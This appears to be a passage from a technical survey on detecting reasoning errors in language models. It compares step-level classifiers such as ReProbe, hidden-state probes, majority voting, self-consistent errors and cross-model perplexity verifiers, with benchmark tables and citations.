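A small classifier attached to the generator removes the need for a second model. *ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) describes one with fewer than 10 million parameters. An earlier version of the paper, *Reasoning with Confidence*, appeared in November 2025 and called the classifier an uncertainty head. *ReProbe* repeats those results and adds a variant that reads hidden states, the vectors a model computes at each layer. The method grew out of earlier classifiers for detecting made-up facts, according to *Verifying language model reasoning from the inside out* (2026), an article by MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where some of the researchers work.

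ReProbe leaves the generator unchanged. For every token in a reasoning step, it reads either the hidden states or a combination of attention weights and the scores of the most likely next tokens. A small transformer processes these features, averages them over the step and estimates the probability that the step is correct.

The training data came from about 32,000 solutions to PRM800K problems. In one version, DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, labeled each step as right or wrong. In the other, the generator labeled its own steps. The table gives the PR-AUC for detecting Qwen3-8B's wrong steps. "Other tasks" are planning and general questions, which weren't in the training data.

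| Method | Mathematics | Other tasks | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.129 | 0.368 | 0.278 |
| Self-certainty | 0.156 | 0.401 | 0.309 |
| Sequence probability | 0.174 | 0.418 | 0.326 |
| Model asked whether its step is true | 0.132 | 0.404 | 0.302 |
| ReProbe, attention and token scores, labeled by the generator | 0.461 | 0.618 | 0.559 |
| ReProbe, attention and token scores, labeled by DeepSeek-R1 | 0.441 | 0.617 | 0.551 |
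| ReProbe, hidden states, labeled by the generator | 0.498 | 0.667 | 0.604 |
| ReProbe, hidden states, labeled by DeepSeek-R1 | 0.488 | 0.639 | 0.582 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model | 0.514 | 0.595 | 0.565 |

Plain sequence probability, the best method that needs no training, improves on random guessing by only 0.048. Asking the model whether its own step is true, and using the probability it gives to "true", does slightly worse and is almost useless on mathematics. A trained classifier adds another 0.23, and switching from attention and token scores to hidden states adds 0.03 to 0.045. Labels from the stronger model don't help.

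### What the labels add

The generator's labels work so well partly because the labeling prompt includes the reference solution, even when the generator grades its own steps. The 2025 version describes the method as not needing verifiable final answers, but the labels in these experiments used reference solutions. The results therefore don't show that a model can learn to find its mistakes from its own judgment alone.

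The main difference between ReProbe and uPRM is that ReProbe reads only the generator but learns to interpret it from answer-based labels, while uPRM uses no labels but usually reads a different model. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) describes a detector that reads only hidden states when in use, but its training still depends on step labels, which are given to a teacher model.

The jump of 0.23 also can't be credited to internal states alone, because the classifier gains both labels and new features. A fairer comparison would train one classifier on output probabilities and another on hidden states, using the same labels. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) comes closer to this in a test where models verify answers. Most of the classifier's advantage came from correcting a badly placed threshold, which could be done using the model's output alone. For example,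 a model might accept everything above 0.5 when 0.8 would be a better cutoff. Internal access added 0.008 to 0.076 to the AUC beyond what adjusting the output could fix.

Classifiers that use a model's internal states seem to have a larger advantage when the baseline is the confidence the model states in words. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a classifier could detect from internal states that a calculation was using corrupted input, while the model's stated confidence mostly reflected whether the answer looked plausible. Stated confidence is a weak baseline, though, so this result doesn't show that token probabilities would have failed to reveal the corruption.

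Better detection of wrong steps may also do little to improve final answers. In the 2025 version's tests with Qwen3-8B, the researchers used each method to choose one of five or ten answers per question. Average accuracy over eight benchmarks was 62.8% with the DeepSeek-labeled classifier, 62.3% with the self-labeled one and 62.7% with plain sequence probability. Taking the answer with the fewest steps gave 61.9%, more than any of the process reward models. Using a single answer, with no selection, gave 59.8%. Trip planning strongly affects these averages because short answers did unusually well there. Without it, the self-labeled classifier would lead sequence probability by about one point.

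Using the classifiers during generation instead gave an average accuracy of 49.1% with self-labeling and 49.9% with DeepSeek's labels, compared with 46.4 to 48.8% for process reward models. All of these are below the 59.8% for a single answer in the other test. The settings probably differed, but the comparison gives no evidence that guided generation was more accurate than unguided generation.

ReProbe's clearest advantage is speed. It graded 500 MATH solutions in 14 seconds, while the process reward models took between 17 seconds and more than 8 minutes. Ni and colleagues also used it as a first filter, running a reward model only on doubtful steps. This avoided about 56% of the reward model's work on MATH without lowering the PR-AUC.

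### Does the signal point to a particular step?

As with whole traces, a classifier can score well on single steps just by recognizing hard questions. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that hidden states from the first step predicted whether a trace would succeed with an AUROC of 0.787, almost as high as the 0.800 from the full trace. Because this signal is nearly complete after step 1, it can't come from a mistake made several steps later. In one model, Qwen2.5-7B, however, the separation between right and wrong traces grew over the trace, from 0.11 to 0.38.

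Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, directly tested locating failures in long traces from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. At regular intervals in each trace, they had the model finish it several times and checked how often it reached the right answer. They defined the failing step as the one after which the model almost never reached the right answer. This step can come later than the first error, because a model sometimes corrects a mistake.

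The baseline rule ignores the content of the trace and always picks a step at a fixed fraction of the trace's length. These failures tend to come late, at a median of 70% of the way through for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model. A classifier trained on the 4B model's failing steps didn't beat the rule in any of ten runs. For the 8B model, the only classifier tested was trained on success rates, and it did worse than the rule every time.

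Hidden states predicted whether the final answer was wrong only slightly better than simple features of the text, such as sentence length and how often the model backtracked. The hidden-state classifier had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models, compared with 0.78 and 0.77 for the classifier that used text features. With a cutoff of 0.5, the hidden-state classifier for the 8B model missed 81% of the traces that had passed a point of no return, compared with 47% of the wrong traces that the model could still have corrected.

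The location of each failing step is uncertain because it is estimated from only 4 to 16 continuations at each tested point. Averaging five classifiers beat the length rule in one of two training setups, so hidden states seem to contain some information about where the failing step is. Subhnil and colleagues suspect that noisy labels obscure some of this information.

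## Errors a model makes confidently and repeatedly

Uncertainty can expose a mistake only if the mistake makes the model's token probabilities less confident or varies from one sample to the next. A mistake learned in training may do neither. Suppose a model's training text often names Sydney as the capital of Australia, so the model assigns "Sydney" a probability of 0.9 and the right answer, "Canberra", 0.1. The entropy at that token is 0.33 nats, less than half that of an even choice between the two. The rest of the answer can be consistent with "Sydney", so the later tokens can stay predictable too. Every new sample comes from the same distribution, so most samples repeat the mistake.

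This differs from long addition, where the same model gave wrong digits confidently but usually got them right when it filled in the digits in a better order.

### Ninety wrong votes out of a hundred

Say the model answers the question 100 times, with 90 answers of Sydney and 10 of Canberra. Majority voting returns Sydney.

Weighting the votes by confidence changes the result only if the right samples score more than nine times as high on average. In DeepConf, 18 against 15 is already a large difference. The rank-based votes of Kang and colleagues don't help. Even if the ten right samples took the top ten places, they would get 955 votes with p = 1, and the wrong ones would get 4,095. Keeping only the ten most confident samples could return Canberra, but at least six of them would have to be right. If confidence is unrelated to correctness among these samples, the chance of that is about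 3 in 100,000.

More samples make the vote more likely to choose the wrong answer here. Canberra's chance of winning is 10% with one sample, 2.8% with three, 0.9% with five and 0.003% with 15. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that whenever a wrong answer is more probable than the right one, the right answer's chance of winning tends to zero as the number of samples grows. For a choice between two answers, *Odds Law* (2026) gives an upper bound on this chance of exp(−2n(½ − p)²), where n is the number of samples and p < ½ is the probability of the right answer.

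Samples can agree on a wrong answer without influencing one another. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, simulated independent votes based on how often a model had given each wrong answer to the same question in other runs. For five open models, the simulation reproduced practically all of the agreement behind wrong majorities. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81 to 93% on GPQA-Diamond and 59 to 78% on AIME problems. A stable preference for one wrong answer per question therefore accounts for most of the agreement.

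### How often voting fails

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) compared a vote over 64 samples with a single sample on GPQA-Diamond. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting gained more on the other questions than it lost on these. Both models are weak on questions this hard, and voting can lower a 10% chance of a right answer by at most ten points.

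High agreement between samples was poor evidence of correctness in this test. When Qwen's samples agreed most, the majority answer was right 52.5% of the time. Confidence in the answer letter was no better a guide. Even in samples that disagreed with the majority, the log-probability of the chosen letter was typically more than 20 nats above that of the next most likely letter. Right and wrong answers to the same question were about equally likely to have a margin above 10 nats, a probability ratio of about 22,000 to 1.

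*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested seven ways of weighting votes with eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations significantly beat a plain majority vote over eight samples. The weighted and plain votes agreed in 98.5% of cases.

When a model's most common answer is wrong, its other samples often don't contain the right one either. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave 150 competition problems to three open reasoning models. When the majority vote over 16 samples was wrong, at least one sample had the right answer only 43% of the time.

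### Collecting self-consistent errors

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the extreme case, in which every sample gives the same wrong answer. They call this a *self-consistent error* and identify it as follows:

1. The model answers a factual question once, always taking the most likely token.
2. If the answer is wrong, the model answers 15 more times with random sampling at a temperature of 0.5.
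3. A language-inference model compares the 16 answers and treats two as equivalent if each implies the other.
4. If all 16 are equivalent, the error is self-consistent. Otherwise it is inconsistent.

The low temperature makes agreement more likely. In the Sydney example, all 15 samples would repeat the error 83% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, but 21% of the time at a temperature of 1. So the number of self-consistent errors depends on the sampling settings as well as what the model has learned.

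The questions came from SciQ, a set of science questions, and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Tan and colleagues tested four types of error detector:

- *Average token probability* uses the log-probabilities of the tokens in the answer.
- *P(True)* asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability it gives to "true".
- *Semantic entropy* groups ten sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups.
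- A *probe* is a small classifier that reads the model's hidden states. It learns from answers marked right or wrong.

The table gives the AUROC for separating right answers from each kind of error, averaged over both datasets and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.754 | 0.563 | 0.19 |
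| P(True) | 0.788 | 0.664 | 0.12 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.463 | 0.42 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.909 | 0.807 | 0.10 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.886 | 0.749 | 0.14 |

Semantic entropy, otherwise the best detector that needs no training, does worse than chance on these errors. Much of this drop follows from how the errors were defined, because Tan and colleagues chose ones where the model's samples agree, and semantic entropy measures disagreement among samples. Samples of correct answers sometimes vary, so correct answers can look less certain than these errors.

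Token probability is only slightly better than chance at detecting self-consistent errors, so a program can't fall back on it when the model's sampled answers agree. The probes do much better, which means the hidden states still contain some evidence of the error. But the probes need labeled answers, and they also lose accuracy on these errors.

### Does model size matter?

Tan and colleagues counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine models, five from Qwen2.5 (3 to 72 billion parameters) and four from Llama 3.1 and 3.2 (1 to 70 billion). Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so self-consistent errors made up a growing share of the total. These models date from 2024 and answered short factual questions without extended reasoning.

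Newer evidence is mixed. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split errors into bias, which persists across attempts, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. They tested Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters with reasoning switched on. On easy MMLU questions, bias made up a larger share of the error in larger models, which fits Tan's finding. On the hardest questions, its share stayed the same or fell as models grew, though that trend was noisy. Averaging the answer probabilities from several attempts by o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, reduced variance in proportion to the number of attempts and left bias unchanged.

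Reasoning can also make wrong answers more alike. Althoubi ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off, so each comparison used the same weights. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. For the 8B model on MATH-500, the probability rose from 0.38 to 0.51. But reasoning also reduced the average share of problems where fewer than half the samples were right from 36.9% to 13.6%, so there were fewer problems on which voting could fail.

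Model size had no such consistent effect in this study. The 32B model's wrong answers matched less often than the 8B model's on all five benchmarks with reasoning off, but on only three of them with reasoning on. This comparison is rough because the two models got different problems wrong.

*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) finds that in larger models, a larger share of errors occur where the right answer still had a probability of at least 0.2 at the deciding token. Sampling again is better suited to these errors, because some samples should contain the right answer.

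Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, reports a less favorable trend for methods that use entropy. The paper measures the squared disagreement between a model's token probabilities and those of a stronger model, then separates the part that depends on the model's own entropy from the part that is independent of it. The independent part grew from 31% of the total at 1.7 billion parameters to 49% at 14 billion. After a false statement, the model's entropy returned to normal within one token, while the independent part lasted up to 23 times longer.

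Larger models still make self-consistent errors, though not always more of them than smaller models do. In *MortarBench* (2026), a test of mortgage processing, GPT-5.5 was 6.8 times as likely to fail on a second version of a task if it had failed on the first. The paper attributes most errors to stable false beliefs. However, a model that guesses on hard tasks and succeeds on easy ones would show the same pattern, since failing the first version suggests the task is hard.

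### A probe on another model's hidden states

If an error is specific to one model's training, a different model may recognize it. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, only 9.6% led Llama-3.1-70B to make the same error consistently. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model, the verifier, read each question and answer. They trained one probe on the verifier's hidden states and another on the generator's, and combined their scores:

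score = (1 − λ) · (generator's probe) + λ · (verifier's probe)

They chose λ using separate labeled data. Across the same models and datasets as before, adding the verifier raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.807 to 0.864. When the probes were trained on one dataset and tested on the other, the average rose from 0.749 to 0.828.

In a test with answers from Qwen2.5-7B, even verifiers with three billion parameters helped a little, raising the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.836 or 0.845. Llama-3.1-70B raised it to 0.879, but Llama's probe alone reached 0.874, so the generator's hidden states added almost nothing. With Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier, the best λ was 1, which gives the generator's hidden states no weight. The gain from large verifiers may therefore come mostly from their greater knowledge.

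### Measuring how surprised a second model is

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, use a second model without training a probe. The verifier reads the question and the generator's finished answer in a single forward pass, and the program records the probability that the verifier gives each answer token. *Cross-model perplexity* is

CMP = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log p_v(y_t)), summed over the T answer tokens

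Here p_v(y_t) is the verifier's probability for token t, given the question and the earlier answer tokens. For a one-token answer, CMP is one divided by the verifier's probability, so it is 1.25 if the probability is 0.8 and 50 if it is 0.02. *Cross-model entropy* is the verifier's average entropy at the same positions. It measures how uncertain the verifier is about each next token, regardless of the probability it assigns to the generator's token.

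The table compares the average AUROC of both signals with that of the generator's own entropy, over 14 or 15 pairs of models with up to eight billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Generator's entropy | Cross-model perplexity | Cross-model entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.595 | 0.727 | 0.625 |
| TriviaQA, with a source text | 0.732 | 0.656 | 0.743 |
| TriviaQA, without a source text | 0.779 | 0.750 | 0.738 |
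| GSM8K | 0.584 | 0.623 | 0.621 |

Both cross-model signals are better than the generator's own uncertainty only on MMLU and GSM8K, although the paper's abstract presents them as better across the benchmarks. On TriviaQA without a source text, the generator's entropy is the best of the three.

The second model helps most where the generator's confidence doesn't indicate whether its answer is right. For OLMo-7B on MMLU, the generator's entropy had an AUROC of 0.503, while cross-model perplexity with Qwen-7B as the verifier reached 0.896. With Llama-3-8B as the verifier, cross-model perplexity was about nine times higher when only the generator was wrong than in the other cases, while the generator's entropy hardly changed.

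The gains on GSM8K are small, perhaps because averaging over a long answer hides a single surprising token, as it does with entropy. Having the verifier solve the problem itself and checking whether the answers match worked far better there, with an AUROC of 0.898, but takes much more computation.

Comparing written answers can also help with larger models. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) combined disagreement within a model with disagreement between models. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, this raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58, still close to chance, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

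### When both models share the error

A verifier that has learned the same false fact as the generator won't give it a high perplexity. Gorbett and Jana give the example of Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B, which are almost equally accurate on TriviaQA with a source text. Cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, compared with 0.85 for Mistral's own entropy. They attribute the low cross-model score to shared failures. But Mistral's perplexity on its own answers had an even lower AUROC of 0.30, so perplexity may have been a poor measure of these answers regardless of which model computed it.

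Other studies measure shared errors directly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, yet a vote among them was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem in rough numerical estimates. Averaging 15 models with independent biases would shrink the typical bias by a factor of 3.87, but these models tended to err in the same direction, so averaging didn't shrink it at all.

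The 87% doesn't contradict the 9.6% overlap that Tan and colleagues found, because the 87% counts only models that were wrong. If a second model failed on 11% of the first model's self-consistent errors and gave the same wrong answer in 87% of those cases, the overlap would be 9.6%. A second model can therefore catch most of these errors if it usually answers correctly, even if the two models nearly always give the same answer when both are wrong.

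That protection may weaken as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. Choosing a verifier from another company may not be enough either. Two models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

### How much internal signals still catch

Defenders of internal signals can argue that many errors are inconsistent and that uncertainty detects these well. In Tan's tests, semantic entropy detected inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.88. In one setting of *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), only about 20% of a Mistral model's false answers were above the threshold for high certainty. Zhang and colleagues found that agreement among samples was a useful but imperfect signal, with an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.85.

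How far this reply holds depends on the mix of errors. If the right answers stay the same, the AUROC over all errors is the average of the AUROCs for self-consistent and inconsistent errors, weighted by how common each kind is. With Tan's averages for semantic entropy, the overall AUROC is 0.80 if 20% of the errors are self-consistent, 0.67 if half are, and 0.55 if 80% are. A larger model that makes fewer inconsistent errors and just as many self-consistent ones would be more accurate, but its uncertainty would be worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

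Selecting among samples also raises the share of errors that are self-consistent. If 30 of 100 errors are self-consistent and selection corrects half of the other 70, the total falls to 65, but 46% of those are self-consistent, up from 30%. Internal signals are thus useful for choosing between samples when they differ, but strong agreement on a hard question doesn't justify skipping an outside check. The same caution applies to what Thoria and colleagues call committed failures, if the model keeps committing to the same wrong approach.

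### What a second model costs

Both remedies only partly meet the goal of having a model check itself without an external verifier. Cross-model perplexity needs no labels or training, but its information about correctness comes from a second model. Tan's method needs both a second model and labeled answers, so it is effectively a trained verifier.

Cross-model perplexity requires only modest computation because the verifier processes the whole answer in one pass instead of writing its own. However, a program still has to keep a second model in memory and run it on every answer. A bigger problem is that a good verifier may make the generator unnecessary. In Gorbett and Jana's tests, the verifier was always at least as accurate as the generator.

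Ma and Zhang tested a program that replaced a model's majority answer when enough of a second model's eight answers agreed on a different one. They tried minimum thresholds from five to eight. At some thresholds, this improved the accuracy of the weakest model, a version of Qwen3-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. But a plain vote over the stronger model's eight answers was more accurate than the combination at every threshold, and it didn't require the weaker model's 16 answers. Combining the two stronger models showed no clear advantage over using the better one alone.

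Running code gave an outside check without a second model. The same model wrote eight programs for each problem, and the system replaced the majority answer if at least six programs returned the same result and it differed from that answer. This corrected 2.6 wrong votes per 100 and overturned no correct ones. Adding eight more written solutions from the same model rarely changed the vote.

None of these checks has been shown to catch an early error while the model is still writing. Tan's probes and cross-model perplexity both score finished answers, and in Gorbett and Jana's tests on MMLU and TriviaQA, those answers were at most eight tokens long. A program could apply cross-model perplexity to each new reasoning step, but it would have to run the verifier many times per answer, and a step with high perplexity may only be an unusual way to solve the problem.
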